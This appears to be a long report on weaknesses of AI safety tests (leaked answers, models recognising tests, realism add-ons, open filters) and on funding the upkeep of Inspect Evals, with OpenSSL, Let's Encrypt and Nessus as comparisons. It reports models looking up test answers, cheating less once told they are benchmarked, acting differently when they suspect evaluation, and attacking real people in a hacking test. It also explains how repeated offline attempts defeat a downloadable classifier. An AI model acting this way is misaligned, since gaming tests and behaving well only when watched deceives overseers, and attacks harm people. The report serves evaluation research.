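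A tester can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. A large drop on the new questions suggests memorisation, although they may be harder. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaker results on CAISI's private tests don't prove that DeepSeek trained on public answers, because those tests also measured different skills from the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

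Public answers can spoil a test even if they never enter the training data, because a model with internet access can look them up during the test. Some models in AISI's hacking tests tried this. Blocking internet access prevents such lookups, but it doesn't stop a model from using answers it memorised in training.

Test authors can add a "canary", a unique string of characters that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it, but this only works if developers look for it. Authors can also keep writing new material, as Anthropic did when it added 70 public scenarios to Petri in January 2026, but those could appear in the training data of the next models.

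Training on a public safety test isn't always dishonest or harmful. A developer may make its model safer by using published examples of dangerous medical advice to teach it to avoid such advice. But the model's score on those examples is then no longer good evidence of how it will handle new ones.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise a test it has never seen, because an invented company with a convenient chance to misbehave looks artificial. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

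The 96% figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 believed it was in a test, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is. The figure also needs a comparison with real use. If Mythos 5.2 asked itself the same question in 90% of ordinary jobs, its suspicion would be a poor indicator of whether it was being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled records of real use as tests.

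Test results suffer most if recognizing a test changes what the model does. peralice added a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and tried the added line in a single environment.

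Anthropic has tried to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether that awareness shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without that awareness. Outsiders can't work this out from the transcripts, because the evidence comes from inside a closed model.

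Safety tests can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

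This makes the problem harder for public tests, because their documentation explains exactly what they measure. A model that has read about Petri in its training data might work out which behaviour a scenario is meant to reveal. Since the effect can raise or lower scores, testers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from each one.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative even if the model thought the situation was artificial. During a hacking test at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people. In later simulations, it often reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore advise evaluators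 to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. Good behaviour loses more of its value as evidence when a model suspects a test, because that suspicion may be why it behaved well.

### Making a test look like real use

Petri's add-on Dish tries to remove the clues that let a target model recognize a test. Meridian Labs' *petri dish* explains that the real product supplies the target's instructions and tools, so the auditor only has to talk to the target as a human user would.

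Kissane and colleagues had tested a simpler version of this idea by giving Petri's auditor a library of real instructions, tool descriptions and code. A judge model compared each audit transcript with real transcripts, one at a time, and had to pick out the audit. The "realism win rate" is how often the judge picked wrongly, so guessing at random would give a rate of 50%.

Across 50 audits designed to tempt a model into cheating on a programming task, the library raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the judge still identified about two-thirds of the audits correctly. The library did not help in a scenario where the model learned that someone was about to shut it down. The win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario in more detail, which raised it to 15%. Adding the library then raised it only to 19.3%, apparently because the scenario itself was recognizable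 as a test.

More realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Kissane and colleagues caution that other models might react differently, or might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain they are in real use.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Supporters of open security software often rely on this idea, because open designs let friendly experts find weaknesses and a secret design may leak anyway.

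The principle works well for much of the software around a test. An attacker who knows how a signing method works still can't forge a signature without the key, and a good sandbox should contain even a model that has read its source code. The principle is harder to apply to test questions and filters.

| System | What can be public | What has to stay secret | How to replace a leaked secret |
|---|---|---|---|
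| Signed package | The signing method | The key | Generate a new key |
| Test with private questions | The framework and scoring rules | The questions | Write and check new questions |
| Downloadable filter | Everything, including the model's weights | Nothing in the filter itself | There is no secret to replace |

Private questions are a bit like a key, but they are harder to replace and to keep secret. A computer can generate a new random key instantly, while good questions may take experts weeks to write. Each use of a question also reveals it to the model, and often to the company that runs the model, whereas a signing key can be used without being revealed. Even if the questions stay secret, a model can still recognise the general style of a test. Dish comes closer to meeting Kerckhoffs's standard, because a model could know exactly how Dish works and still struggle to tell an audit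 from a normal working session, provided the auditor played the user convincingly.

A downloadable safety classifier fails the standard because it has no key. Anyone with a copy can try different wordings on their own computer until one gets through. Suppose the classifier catches 99% of an attacker's attempts and each attempt is independent. With 500 private attempts, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding at least one message that passes. They can then send that message to a platform that uses the same classifier and policy. If the attacker had to experiment on the platform and lost the account after five failures, the chance would be about 5%.

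Attackers can also practise against a closed filter by opening more accounts, but its operator can notice the attempts, slow them down and change the filter. Platforms that use an open filter can recover part of this advantage by adding checks that outsiders can't rehearse against, such as account age, past behaviour and human review. A platform that uses gpt-oss-safeguard can also keep the details of its policy private, though users need to know the rules well enough to follow them.

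Openness has benefits for filters too. Researchers can find the same weaknesses as attackers, and a platform can measure the filter's accuracy on its own messages before relying on it. But if the publisher rarely releases an improved version, attackers can keep using a weakness long after researchers have reported it.

### Private questions in an open framework

One compromise is to publish the software and keep the questions private. CAISI did this when it ran its private programming test, PortBench, alongside tests on Inspect, and Anthropic keeps its largest set of audit scenarios private. Outsiders can then check whether the framework runs and scores correctly and use it with their own questions, but they can't check the private questions for wrong answers, bad configurations or bias.

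Private tests can contain serious faults. The four incidents at Anthropic all occurred in hacking tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Publishing the configuration might have helped someone notice the mistake sooner, though public tests can also go unread.

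Private questions are also hard to share. Abbas and colleagues explain that researchers restrict access in different ways, which makes it difficult for Inspect Evals to get results on such tests. They propose a central, trusted system that would hold private questions and run models on them. To test a closed model, the system would still have to send the questions to the model's developer, unless the developer let it run the model on a computer the developer couldn't read. An open-weight model avoids this problem because whoever holds the questions can run the model locally.

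One organization should hold the test questions and another should audit them, and neither should sell the models being compared. For example, a government institute could hold the questions while a nonprofit checked a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. The audit need not be very expensive. If the nonprofit examined 60 random questions and found no faults, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the whole set were faulty. It would also need to read some transcripts, because a sound question can still produce a bad result if a tool fails.

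The holder can publish a checksum of the full set of questions before testing begins. When the questions are too old to be useful, it can release them, and anyone can confirm that they match the checksum. This would reveal whether the holder had changed the questions after seeing the scores and let the public look for mistakes that the auditor missed. By then, however, the models in the test may have been on sale for months.

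## What upkeep costs and who does it

Anyone can point out a fault in a public test, but it stays until a maintainer has time to fix it. Maintaining an AI testing tool involves six main tasks.

| Task | Example | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing changes | Checking a proposed correction to a scoring rule | Good fixes wait, or bad ones get in |
| Fixing bugs | Repairing a tool that a test should give the model | Scores stay too low |
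| Following new model interfaces | Connecting the software to a company's new AI agent | Testers can't run the newest models |
| Updating dependencies | Making the tests work with a new version of Python | Tests crash or change unnoticed |
| Answering users | Helping an institute that is about to start a testing exercise | Users give up or write their own version |
| Handling security reports | Finding out whether a reported weakness is real | Attackers may use it first |

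Much of this work only keeps a tool running as other people's software changes. Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), released in September, required Inspect 0.3.261 or later and did not support Python 3.14. Two months later, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* required Inspect 0.3.285, and the maintainers expected all but one of the tests to run on Python 3.14.

New AI products create more work of this kind. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect* describes an engineer who planned to spend two months on Inspect and its related projects but stayed for seven. The engineer had 56 changes accepted, 25 of them in Inspect Evals. Several of the new features connected Inspect to Google's AI agents.

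### Inspect Evals runs short of staff

Arcadia Impact published its budget and staffing for Inspect Evals when it sought funding in autumn 2025. The UK AI Security Institute had paid Arcadia Impact to manage the collection since January, and the work delivered by autumn was worth about £110,000.

Arcadia Impact asked the institute to fund 3.0 full-time posts for September to November, up from 1.5, but received enough for 1.2. The contract was worth £53,000. The institute's budget was tight, and that sum now had to include 20% value-added tax.

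The maintainers aimed to respond to each proposed change and bug report within three days, and to follow-up messages about a change within 24 hours. Past data suggested they would need at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week, to meet these targets more than 80% of the time, but they expected to have fewer than 45 hours.

Sixty-eight hours is 1.7 full-time posts, so the contract did not cover even the minimum needed to answer people promptly. That minimum left out management, growth in demand, time to look for faults before users ran into them, and urgent requests from important users, who sometimes needed help within about 24 hours.

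The planned team had six people working 109 to 133 hours a week in total. Only the technical lead was full-time, and he was due to start in mid-October, about halfway through the contract. The others included an engineer with a job at an Australian bank, a student writing an honours thesis and a contractor who also worked for Anthropic. A small project can get skilled people this way, but their other commitments may take priority when a test breaks.

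Arcadia Impact sought another $50,000, which would have raised its three-month budget to £90,000 and paid for about three posts. At that rate, a full year would cost £360,000, or about $490,000 at the exchange rate the proposal implies. Two Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation pay more than that in fees.

The money came through Manifund, a platform where selected individuals, called regrantors, decide how to spend donors' money. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from his regranting budget. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, supplied the last $20,000. Hobbhahn wrote that a large funder should provide "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars", and Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over in the long term.

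According to Arcadia Impact, the collection's users also included METR, CAISI and the research organisation RAND. Any of them would have benefited from faster repairs, but individuals did the repair work, much as the theory of public goods would predict.

### Volunteers also need managers

Arcadia Impact used volunteers to add tests to the collection. Abbas and colleagues describe groups that ran for five weeks, each with one project manager overseeing five to ten engineers. Each volunteer wrote a plan, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed, and then built the test. Pairs of volunteers checked each other's work on part of the data. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported the coordination.

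The volunteers were unpaid, but each evaluation they finished added to the maintainers' work. Whenever someone changed an evaluation, people had to repeat the manual checks. The collection grew from more than 70 evaluations in July 2025 to more than 90 that September. Forty-five hours a week spread over 90 evaluations comes to half an hour a week for each.

By May 2026, it had more than 120 implementations containing over 200 tasks, which is probably why the UK AI Security Institute counts more than 200 evaluations.

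Arcadia Impact requested statements from contributors to support its funding proposal, and those it quoted praised the maintainers' speed. One had five out of six changes reviewed within three business days. But Arcadia Impact also acknowledged that slow responses were a significant problem for users and contributors.

### Why new tests now stay with their authors

Arcadia Impact used to maintain Inspect Evals. During that time, Jay, the project's head of technology and standards, said in a forum comment that a restructure was under way and its outcome uncertain. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the package, though its author field still names the UK AI Security Institute.

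On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. Its *About the Register* attributes the decision to two conflicts that worsened as the collection grew.

One trade-off is between reproducibility and ease of use. Suppose one test reproduces its published scores only with version 3 of a library, while another needs version 4. If the maintainers require those exact versions, users can't install the two tests together. If they allow any version, the scores may change. They could put each test in its own isolated environment, but that would make the collection harder to use and develop.

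The other conflict is between quality and ease of entry. Users want reliable tests, which require thorough checks. But if every test has to pass those checks before it joins the collection, many useful tests may never be added, and the maintainers have to spend time checking tests that few people will run.

Authors now list their tests in the register instead. Each entry uses a checksum to identify one exact version of the code in the author's own repository, which avoids the weakness of Trivy's movable version tags. Users install each registered test separately, so an update to one test can't break another.

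Inspect Evals automatically checks that an entry's repository is public, that the listed version exists and that no other test has the same name. For new entries and major changes, Anthropic's Claude also reads the code. It checks that the description is accurate and looks for dangers such as credential theft or model-written code running outside a sandbox. Authors can appeal if Claude blocks an entry, and maintainers can overrule Claude.

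These checks do not show that the answers are correct or that the test measures what its author intended. If the author fixes a scoring error in the test's repository, people who use the register will keep getting the faulty version until someone updates the entry.

Helm, a tool for installing software on large groups of computers, made a similar change. Its single collection of packages also grew too big to sustain, so the project moved the packages to separate repositories and listed them in a central index.

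The register should save the maintainers a lot of work, but much of it passes to the test authors. Someone who runs ten registered tests may therefore depend on ten authors, some of whom have moved on to other projects.

### Why outsiders can no longer submit fixes

By 25 September, the project had also begun accepting pull requests (proposed code changes on GitHub) for existing tests only from contributors it had approved in advance. Others can report a fault and upload Inspect logs that demonstrate it, which the maintainers use to judge its severity and cause.

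Neither package page explains the limit. The reasons for creating the register don't explain it either, because they concern new tests and the limit also covers corrections to old ones.

Some open-source projects now restrict outside code, most likely because reviewing it takes longer than writing a fix with AI. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes several projects that do so for this reason but still invite reports and discussion. OpenAI's coding tool Codex accepts code by invitation only, and the web browser project Ladybird no longer accepts public pull requests. In 2026, GitHub added settings that let projects block pull requests or restrict them to collaborators.

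Inspect Evals fits this pattern. Jay wrote that work on AI agents had taken up most of one quarter, and the maintainers have written instructions for agents that review code and look for problems across the whole collection. An agent may be able to write a fix quickly once it has a log showing what went wrong, so the log may be more useful to the project than an outsider's code.

However, the limit may make it harder to find future maintainers. The project's main senior engineer in 2025 joined Arcadia Impact's engineering team as a volunteer in 2024. A newcomer can no longer show the same ability just by sending in good fixes. Robles and German also warn that maintainers may tend to approve people like themselves, which would narrow the group over time.

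The instructions for Inspect Evals contributors are inconsistent. The contribution guide still says that bug fixes are welcome and will be reviewed within a couple of days. It probably predates the limit, but a newcomer who follows it could spend a day on a correction that nobody will review.

The instructions for registering a test also conflict. *About the Register* tells authors to open an issue (a written request) and lists four requirements. The user guide tells them to open a pull request and lists three, omitting the requirement to use fixed versions of external files. If the contributor limit also covers the register, a new author can't follow the user guide without prior approval.

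### Rules for AI-written contributions

Inspect Evals encourages the use of coding agents, provided a person reviews the code. Contributors must write their own replies to human reviewers, and the maintainers promise to label their own AI-written comments.

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined the rules of 67 prominent open-source projects and identified three approaches. Forty projects mainly accepted AI-assisted work under special conditions, such as disclosure. Fourteen mainly rejected it. The other 13 relied on ordinary quality standards, regardless of the tools used. Inspect Evals would belong to the first group.

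Projects that reject AI-written code often worry about its legal status. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, declines such code because it considers the copyright position unsettled, an objection that better models won't remove.

Elsewhere, the most consistent complaint is about reviewers' time. A developer of the security tool Metasploit described AI-assisted submissions that looked neat but did nothing they were supposed to do. Reviewers can't reject such code at a glance, as they might once have rejected careless work.

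Yang and colleagues found 12 strategies for dealing with these problems. Most of them protect maintainers by making contributors do more.

| Rule | Benefit to maintainers | Cost to contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | They know how closely to check the work | Honest people may fear worse treatment |
| Supply test results or other evidence | They have less to verify | Each submission takes longer to prepare |
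| Agree on the problem before writing code | They see fewer unwanted features | Quick contributions become harder |
| Limit each newcomer's open pull requests | Their queue stays shorter | Newcomers wait longer |
| Close outside pull requests | They avoid almost all outside review | Outsiders lose their usual way into the project |

Some projects have stricter rules for security reports because maintainers investigate those first, so a false one interrupts other work. For example, llama.cpp, which runs AI models on ordinary computers, requires a working demonstration of the weakness. This requirement filters out invented reports but may also exclude a useful warning from someone who can't build an attack.

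Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories for similar rules and detected them in 245, or about 12%. Adding 36 well-known projects and organisations brought the total to 281 policies. Of these, about 83% permitted or encouraged AI-written code, 15% forbade it and 49% required disclosure.

AI policies are changing fast. Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, all but eight of them dating from 2026, and found that maintainers had already revised about half.

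There is little evidence on how well the rules work. Yang and colleagues analysed projects' written rules but not whether the projects enforced them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research linking explicit policies to more disclosure and richer discussion during review, but well-organised projects may be more likely to have all three.

A policy doesn't necessarily limit how much work arrives. None of the policies examined in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) capped the number of submissions, though Yang and colleagues found such a cap elsewhere, at Jaeger, a tool for tracing faults in large software systems.

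Maintainers can also use AI to review submissions, but that costs money. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, the AutoGPT project built a system that assigns eight agents to a pull request and runs all the software. It was so expensive that the project now uses it only for very small and very large changes.

### Most robustness tools have gone quiet

Judging by the record of older testing tools, few seem to stay active for long. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 tools that test how well AI models cope with altered or hostile input, such as an image subtly changed to fool a classifier. Eleven of the tools came from an earlier comparison, and the other 17 were those that qualified out of 334 candidates found on GitHub.

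A tool counted as active if anyone had changed the main version of its code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Only five of the 28 tools were active. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had archived its repository, making it read-only.

Owotogbe and colleagues also estimated how long tools stay active, using a method that accounts for the five that were still active. The median time from a tool's first change until it counted as inactive was 40.6 months. About 92% of tools were still active after one year, and 30% after five.

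The paper also gives a conflicting median of 34.7 months. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the lower one probably measures the time to the last change and the higher one includes the following 180 days without changes. Either way, a typical tool stopped changing after about three years.

A tool's star count was a poor guide to whether it was still active. CleverHans had the most stars in the sample, at 6,402, and 221 people had starred it in 2025, but its last change was in 2023. ASTRA-RL, a new tool, had 25 stars and was active. Stars accumulate over the years and people rarely remove them, so they partly measure how well known a tool used to be.

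Company backing did not guarantee upkeep either. In the paper's table of projects, two of the seven tools from companies were active, compared with three of the 20 from universities. These numbers are too small to show whether companies or universities maintain their tools better. Counterfit, an earlier Microsoft testing tool, was inactive.

The most heavily developed active tool was the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM gave to a Linux Foundation body in 2020. More than 100 people have contributed to it. Yet reported issues took an average of 173 days to close, so even an active project with a foundation behind it may be slow to help users.

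Inactive software can still work. A finished library of attacks on image classifiers may need few changes, especially if researchers run it with the same old package versions. A scanner such as garak has to connect to commercial models whose interfaces keep changing, so it would probably become less useful much sooner if it went inactive. The sample doesn't include garak, PyRIT or Inspect, and only three of its tools were designed mainly for large language models.

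Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses a test as evidence of safety should record the tool's exact version, its dependencies and whether the tool was still active at the time. This would help later readers judge whether an old result came from software that was already out of date.

### Five ways to pay for upkeep

Each of the main sources of money for upkeep has its own weakness.

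| Source | Example | What it makes fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Government contract | The UK institute's payments for Inspect Evals | Staffing, which can shrink at each renewal |
| Grants | The regrantors' $50,000 | Continuity, because the work may stop when the grant ends |
| Company staff | NVIDIA's engineers on garak | Independence, and the work itself if the company reassigns its engineers |
| Membership fees | The Agentic AI Foundation | The influence of users who can't afford a vote |
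| Paid services | Musubi's hosting of Coop | Help for users who don't pay |

The main problem with the government contract for Inspect Evals in 2025 was its short term. A good engineer may not leave a permanent job for a project with three months of funding, and managers who have to keep looking for money have less time to run the project. A multi-year contract would help with both problems.

Grants can arrive quickly and pay for work that no customer has ordered. The $50,000 was meant as bridge funding while Arcadia Impact looked for longer-term support. But donors often prefer to fund new projects, and maintaining an existing collection gives them little to announce.

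Company staff can provide far more engineering time than a small grant can fund, and their work is least likely to be cut when the company itself needs the tool, as Discord needs Osprey.

Membership fees can raise large amounts for some foundations but not others. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Linux Foundation brought in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, brought in $2.4 million. Three full-time posts at Inspect Evals would cost about a fifth of Apache's income. The Linux Foundation could easily pay for them, but its income supports many projects, and members may prefer to spend it on software they sell.

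Paid services work well for Coop because a platform loses money or breaks the law if its moderation system fails. Inspect Evals has fewer potential customers, and many are researchers with small budgets. It could still charge large institutes for guaranteed help within 24 hours and keep the code free. That income could pay for engineers who also fix bugs for everyone, but researchers who don't pay might wait longer when an institute has an urgent problem.

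## What earlier open-source security projects show about survival

OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts connections between computers, became the best-known example of a security tool that almost everyone used without paying for it. Banks, phone makers and governments all relied on it, but in early 2014 only one of its developers had no other full-time job. That was slightly less staffing than Inspect Evals could pay for in autumn 2025.

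### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

According to *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed* (Ericson, 2026), volunteers took up the work after the creators of SSLeay, an older library, left to join the security company RSA. By 2014, OpenSSL was the default encryption library on Android phones.

On 7 April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL's version of a feature that lets two computers check that their connection is still open. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was thousands of characters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and private keys. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that between 24% and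 55% of popular encrypted websites were open to the attack.

The faulty code had been public for about two years. A co-author of the feature's specification wrote it, and the OpenSSL team reviewed it. *OpenSSL after Heartbleed*, an account of a talk by two team members, adds that no existing source-code analysis tool had reported the bug.

Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, described its finances that April in a post reproduced by Zeus News. Outright donations came to about $2,000 a year. The project's foundation also sold support contracts and consulting at $250 an hour, so the $2,000 sometimes quoted as the project's whole budget was only part of it. The foundation never took in as much as $1 million in a year. With few exceptions, its customers paid for features or certifications they wanted for themselves, not for reviewing code or fixing old bugs.

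The foundation also had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. Very few people knew the code well enough to do the work, and most of them had other jobs, so more customers would not have helped. By then, users had reported almost 1,500 problems that the team had not dealt with.

In the week or so after the news broke, roughly 200 people donated a total of about $9,000, enough to pay for 36 hours of work at the foundation's rate. Marquess wanted at least six full-time team members and thought the companies and governments using OpenSSL should pay for them.

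### What the rescue money changed

The Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to collect money from companies for neglected projects. By 29 May 2014, the initiative had announced an audit of OpenSSL and the first projects to receive funding (Linux Foundation, 2014). It paid two people to work on OpenSSL full-time for three years, and donations paid for two more. The OpenSSL team grew from two main developers to 15 members by December.

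Walden measured the effect by fitting separate trend lines to the months before and after an event, then estimating the jump between them. Changes rose from about 46 a month to about 169, and the number of people making them rose from 7 to about 21. Large improvements to the code began only in February 2015, ten months after Heartbleed. The team spent those ten months recruiting, writing policies and planning, so a funder who judged the rescue after six months would have seen little of its benefit.

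The team then removed support for obsolete computers and insecure protocols, which helped cut the code by about 11%. It also split long functions into shorter ones. From July 2014, a core team member had to approve every submission, and by 2017 the project required two approvals. The number of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of the code, grew from 42 to 152.

Reported vulnerabilities also rose sharply before they fell.

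| Period | Vulnerabilities reported per year | Average severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| 2017 to 2019 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

The increase in reported vulnerabilities mostly reflects how hard people were looking for them. Only 5 of the 91 reported from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. A short list of known vulnerabilities is therefore poor evidence that a neglected tool is safe.

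The 2016 audit of OpenSSL seems to have played a fairly small part. The auditors found several possible bugs, but only one of the project's vulnerability reports credits them. Sixteen reports name the technique that found the fault, and all of them name fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs. A free fuzzing service run by Google found nine of those faults. Most reports name no technique, so this only hints that constant automated testing found more than the audit did.

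Walden's method cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the publicity, because both arrived at once. Publicity alone might have attracted more volunteers. But 60% of the people who contributed after Heartbleed made only one change, and they probably could not have reorganised the whole library without full-time staff.

The Core Infrastructure Initiative had less success elsewhere. It funded both the Network Time Protocol project, whose software synchronizes computers' clocks, and NTPsec, a hostile fork. Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited* reports that this funding seems to have done little to relieve the chronic shortage of money and staff, and left two rival projects in place of one. The initiative renewed neither grant for 2017. Its successor at the Linux Foundation is OpenSSF, whose Alpha-Omega fund has paid for another audit of OpenSSL, according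 to OpenSSL Foundation (2024).

### How OpenSSL supports itself now

The improvements outlasted the grant. Walden found that the code's complexity was still falling in 2019 and that the project still followed the practices it had adopted after Heartbleed. The grant was temporary, though, and the team tried several ways to replace it.

OpenSSL (2023) explained that its sponsorship was too small and unstable to hire people. Contracts for particular features didn't bring in reliable income either. Since 2020, support contracts have been the project's main source of income. By August 2023, it had just over 70 of them, which paid for eight people to work full-time.

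Customers mostly wanted either fixes for old versions of OpenSSL that they still ran or a way to comply with FIPS, the American government's standard for cryptographic software. Those who needed FIPS compliance paid to put their own brand on OpenSSL's certificate. TaoSecurity's *Notes from OISF Meeting in DC* (2009) had described FIPS approval for OpenSSL as "something everybody wanted but no one wanted to fund alone", which sums up the volunteer's dilemma. OpenSSL got past the dilemma by selling branded certificates to customers separately. The library remains a public good, but the support and branded certificates are club goods, available only to those who pay.

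The business has kept growing. OpenSSL Corporation (2026), the company that now sells the contracts, reports that it had 21 staff in 2025, earned all its revenue from support and nearly broke even. Customers renewed 86% of contracts. A separate nonprofit, the OpenSSL Foundation, also employs developers and does accept sponsorship, including from Bloomberg and Microsoft.

Volunteers still matter, but they do far more writing than reviewing. OpenSSL publishes statistics on who did the work in 2025.

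| Group | Share of changes to the code | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL's two organisations | 49.9% | 71.8% |
| Other companies | 29.5% | 26.0% |
| Individuals | 20.6% | 2.2% |

Inspect Evals had the same imbalance when volunteers were adding tests faster than its few paid engineers could check them. OpenSSL already depended on employer-funded work before the latest expansion. In the year to July 2023, people paid by their employers to work on it wrote 87% of non-trivial changes, by the project's own count in *Who writes OpenSSL?* (2023).

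Users have some formal influence over OpenSSL's priorities through committees they elect, though the committees only advise. OpenSSL Corporation's 2026 election results include seats for academics as well as large businesses. Academics don't have to buy these seats, whereas a company has to buy a seat at the Agentic AI Foundation.

### Let's Encrypt runs a free service

Unlike OpenSSL users, Let's Encrypt users depend on a service that somebody has to run every day. A browser warns visitors away from an encrypted website unless the site has a certificate, a file in which a trusted organisation confirms who controls the site's name. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) runs Let's Encrypt, which has issued these certificates for free since 2015.

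Let's Encrypt appealed to people for its automation as well as its price. Getting a certificate used to involve manual work, and someone had to remember to renew it. With Let's Encrypt, software on the website's server requests a certificate and is given a challenge, such as placing a particular file at a particular address on the site. If the file appears, Let's Encrypt takes this as evidence that the applicant controls the site and issues the certificate. The software repeats the process before the certificate expires. Hosting companies can therefore manage certificates for millions of customers who know nothing about them.

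Let's Encrypt also needed browsers to accept its certificates. IdenTrust, an authority that browsers already trusted, vouched for them, so visitors did not need to update anything. Let's Encrypt's *10 Years of Let’s Encrypt Certificates* (2025) reports that a large majority of browsers and other programs could accept its first certificate. A new authority without such backing might have had to wait years for people to replace their old phones and computers.

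Later rules have made automation even more valuable. By 2029, publicly trusted authorities may not issue certificates that last more than 47 days, so anyone who renews by hand will have to do it about eight times a year.

As Let's Encrypt grew, its yearly cost per website fell from 5.7 cents in 2017 to 1.7 cents in early 2020. In a statement quoted by Cyber Security News, it said that in 2017 it had 11 full-time staff, a budget of $2.61 million and about 46 million websites to serve. By early 2020, it had 13 staff, a budget of about $3.35 million and nearly 192 million websites.

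The number of websites rose from 492 million to 762 million during 2025, according to ISRG (2025). ISRG lists 25 staff, but they also work on other projects, and Let's Encrypt accounts for about half of ISRG's spending. Willison notes in *10 Years of Let's Encrypt* that the share of pages Firefox users load over encrypted connections has risen from 39% at the start of 2016 to about 80%. ISRG's director, Josh Aas, does not claim all the credit for the growth of encryption.

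Sponsorships provided 40% of ISRG's income in the first ten months of 2025, grants 24% and other contributions 23%. Fundraising accounted for about 12% of spending, and four of the 25 staff work on it. ISRG has since announced a €1 million grant from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to prepare Let's Encrypt for quantum computers (ISRG).

ISRG takes a lot of corporate money, but companies don't hold a majority on its board. Four of its ten directors work for Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Mozilla and the hosting company OVHcloud. The others include a professor, a technologist from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and an independent chair. One of the four, David Nalley of Amazon, also chairs the board of the Agentic AI Foundation, where large companies hold nearly all the votes.

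Let's Encrypt's main crisis came in January 2022, when a technical error in how it checked applicants forced it to revoke about two million certificates. Websites whose software did not detect the revocation could have stopped working properly. Let's Encrypt's engineers responded by designing a way for a certificate authority to tell that software to renew early, which became an internet standard in 2025.

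Companies probably find Let's Encrypt easier to support than OpenSSL because the effect of not paying would be quick and obvious. If the service shut down, its certificates would start expiring within weeks and browsers would show warnings on the websites that used them. A neglected library can keep working for years while its faults accumulate.

### Nessus closes its source

Renaud Deraison was 18 when he released Nessus, a scanner that searches computers on a network for known weaknesses. Its engine is separate from its tests, which are small and called plugins, much as Inspect is separate from the evaluations that run on it. Deraison estimated that 75,000 organisations used Nessus by 2005. By then Tenable, a company he had co-founded, paid for its development and controlled the code.

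Tenable began charging for faster access to new plugins in late 2004. On 5 October 2005, Deraison announced that the next version, Nessus 3, would be free of charge but no longer open source. His reasons were that competitors were selling devices that ran Nessus and that "virtually nobody" had helped improve the engine in six years (LeMay, 2005, *Nessus security tool closes its source*).

That second complaint was probably a bit too strong. In Tenable's *Nessus turns 10!*, Deraison credits Michel Arboi with adding encryption support to the engine and leading a rewrite of the plugin language. Still, two or three good contributors among 75,000 organisations is not many, and it fits Johnson's prediction that the share of free-riding users will rise as a project grows.

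Deraison also reported that the code improved after Tenable closed it. Users could no longer diagnose crashes themselves, so his team had to write better diagnostic tools, which helped them find an old bug. He acknowledged that an open project could have built the same tools.

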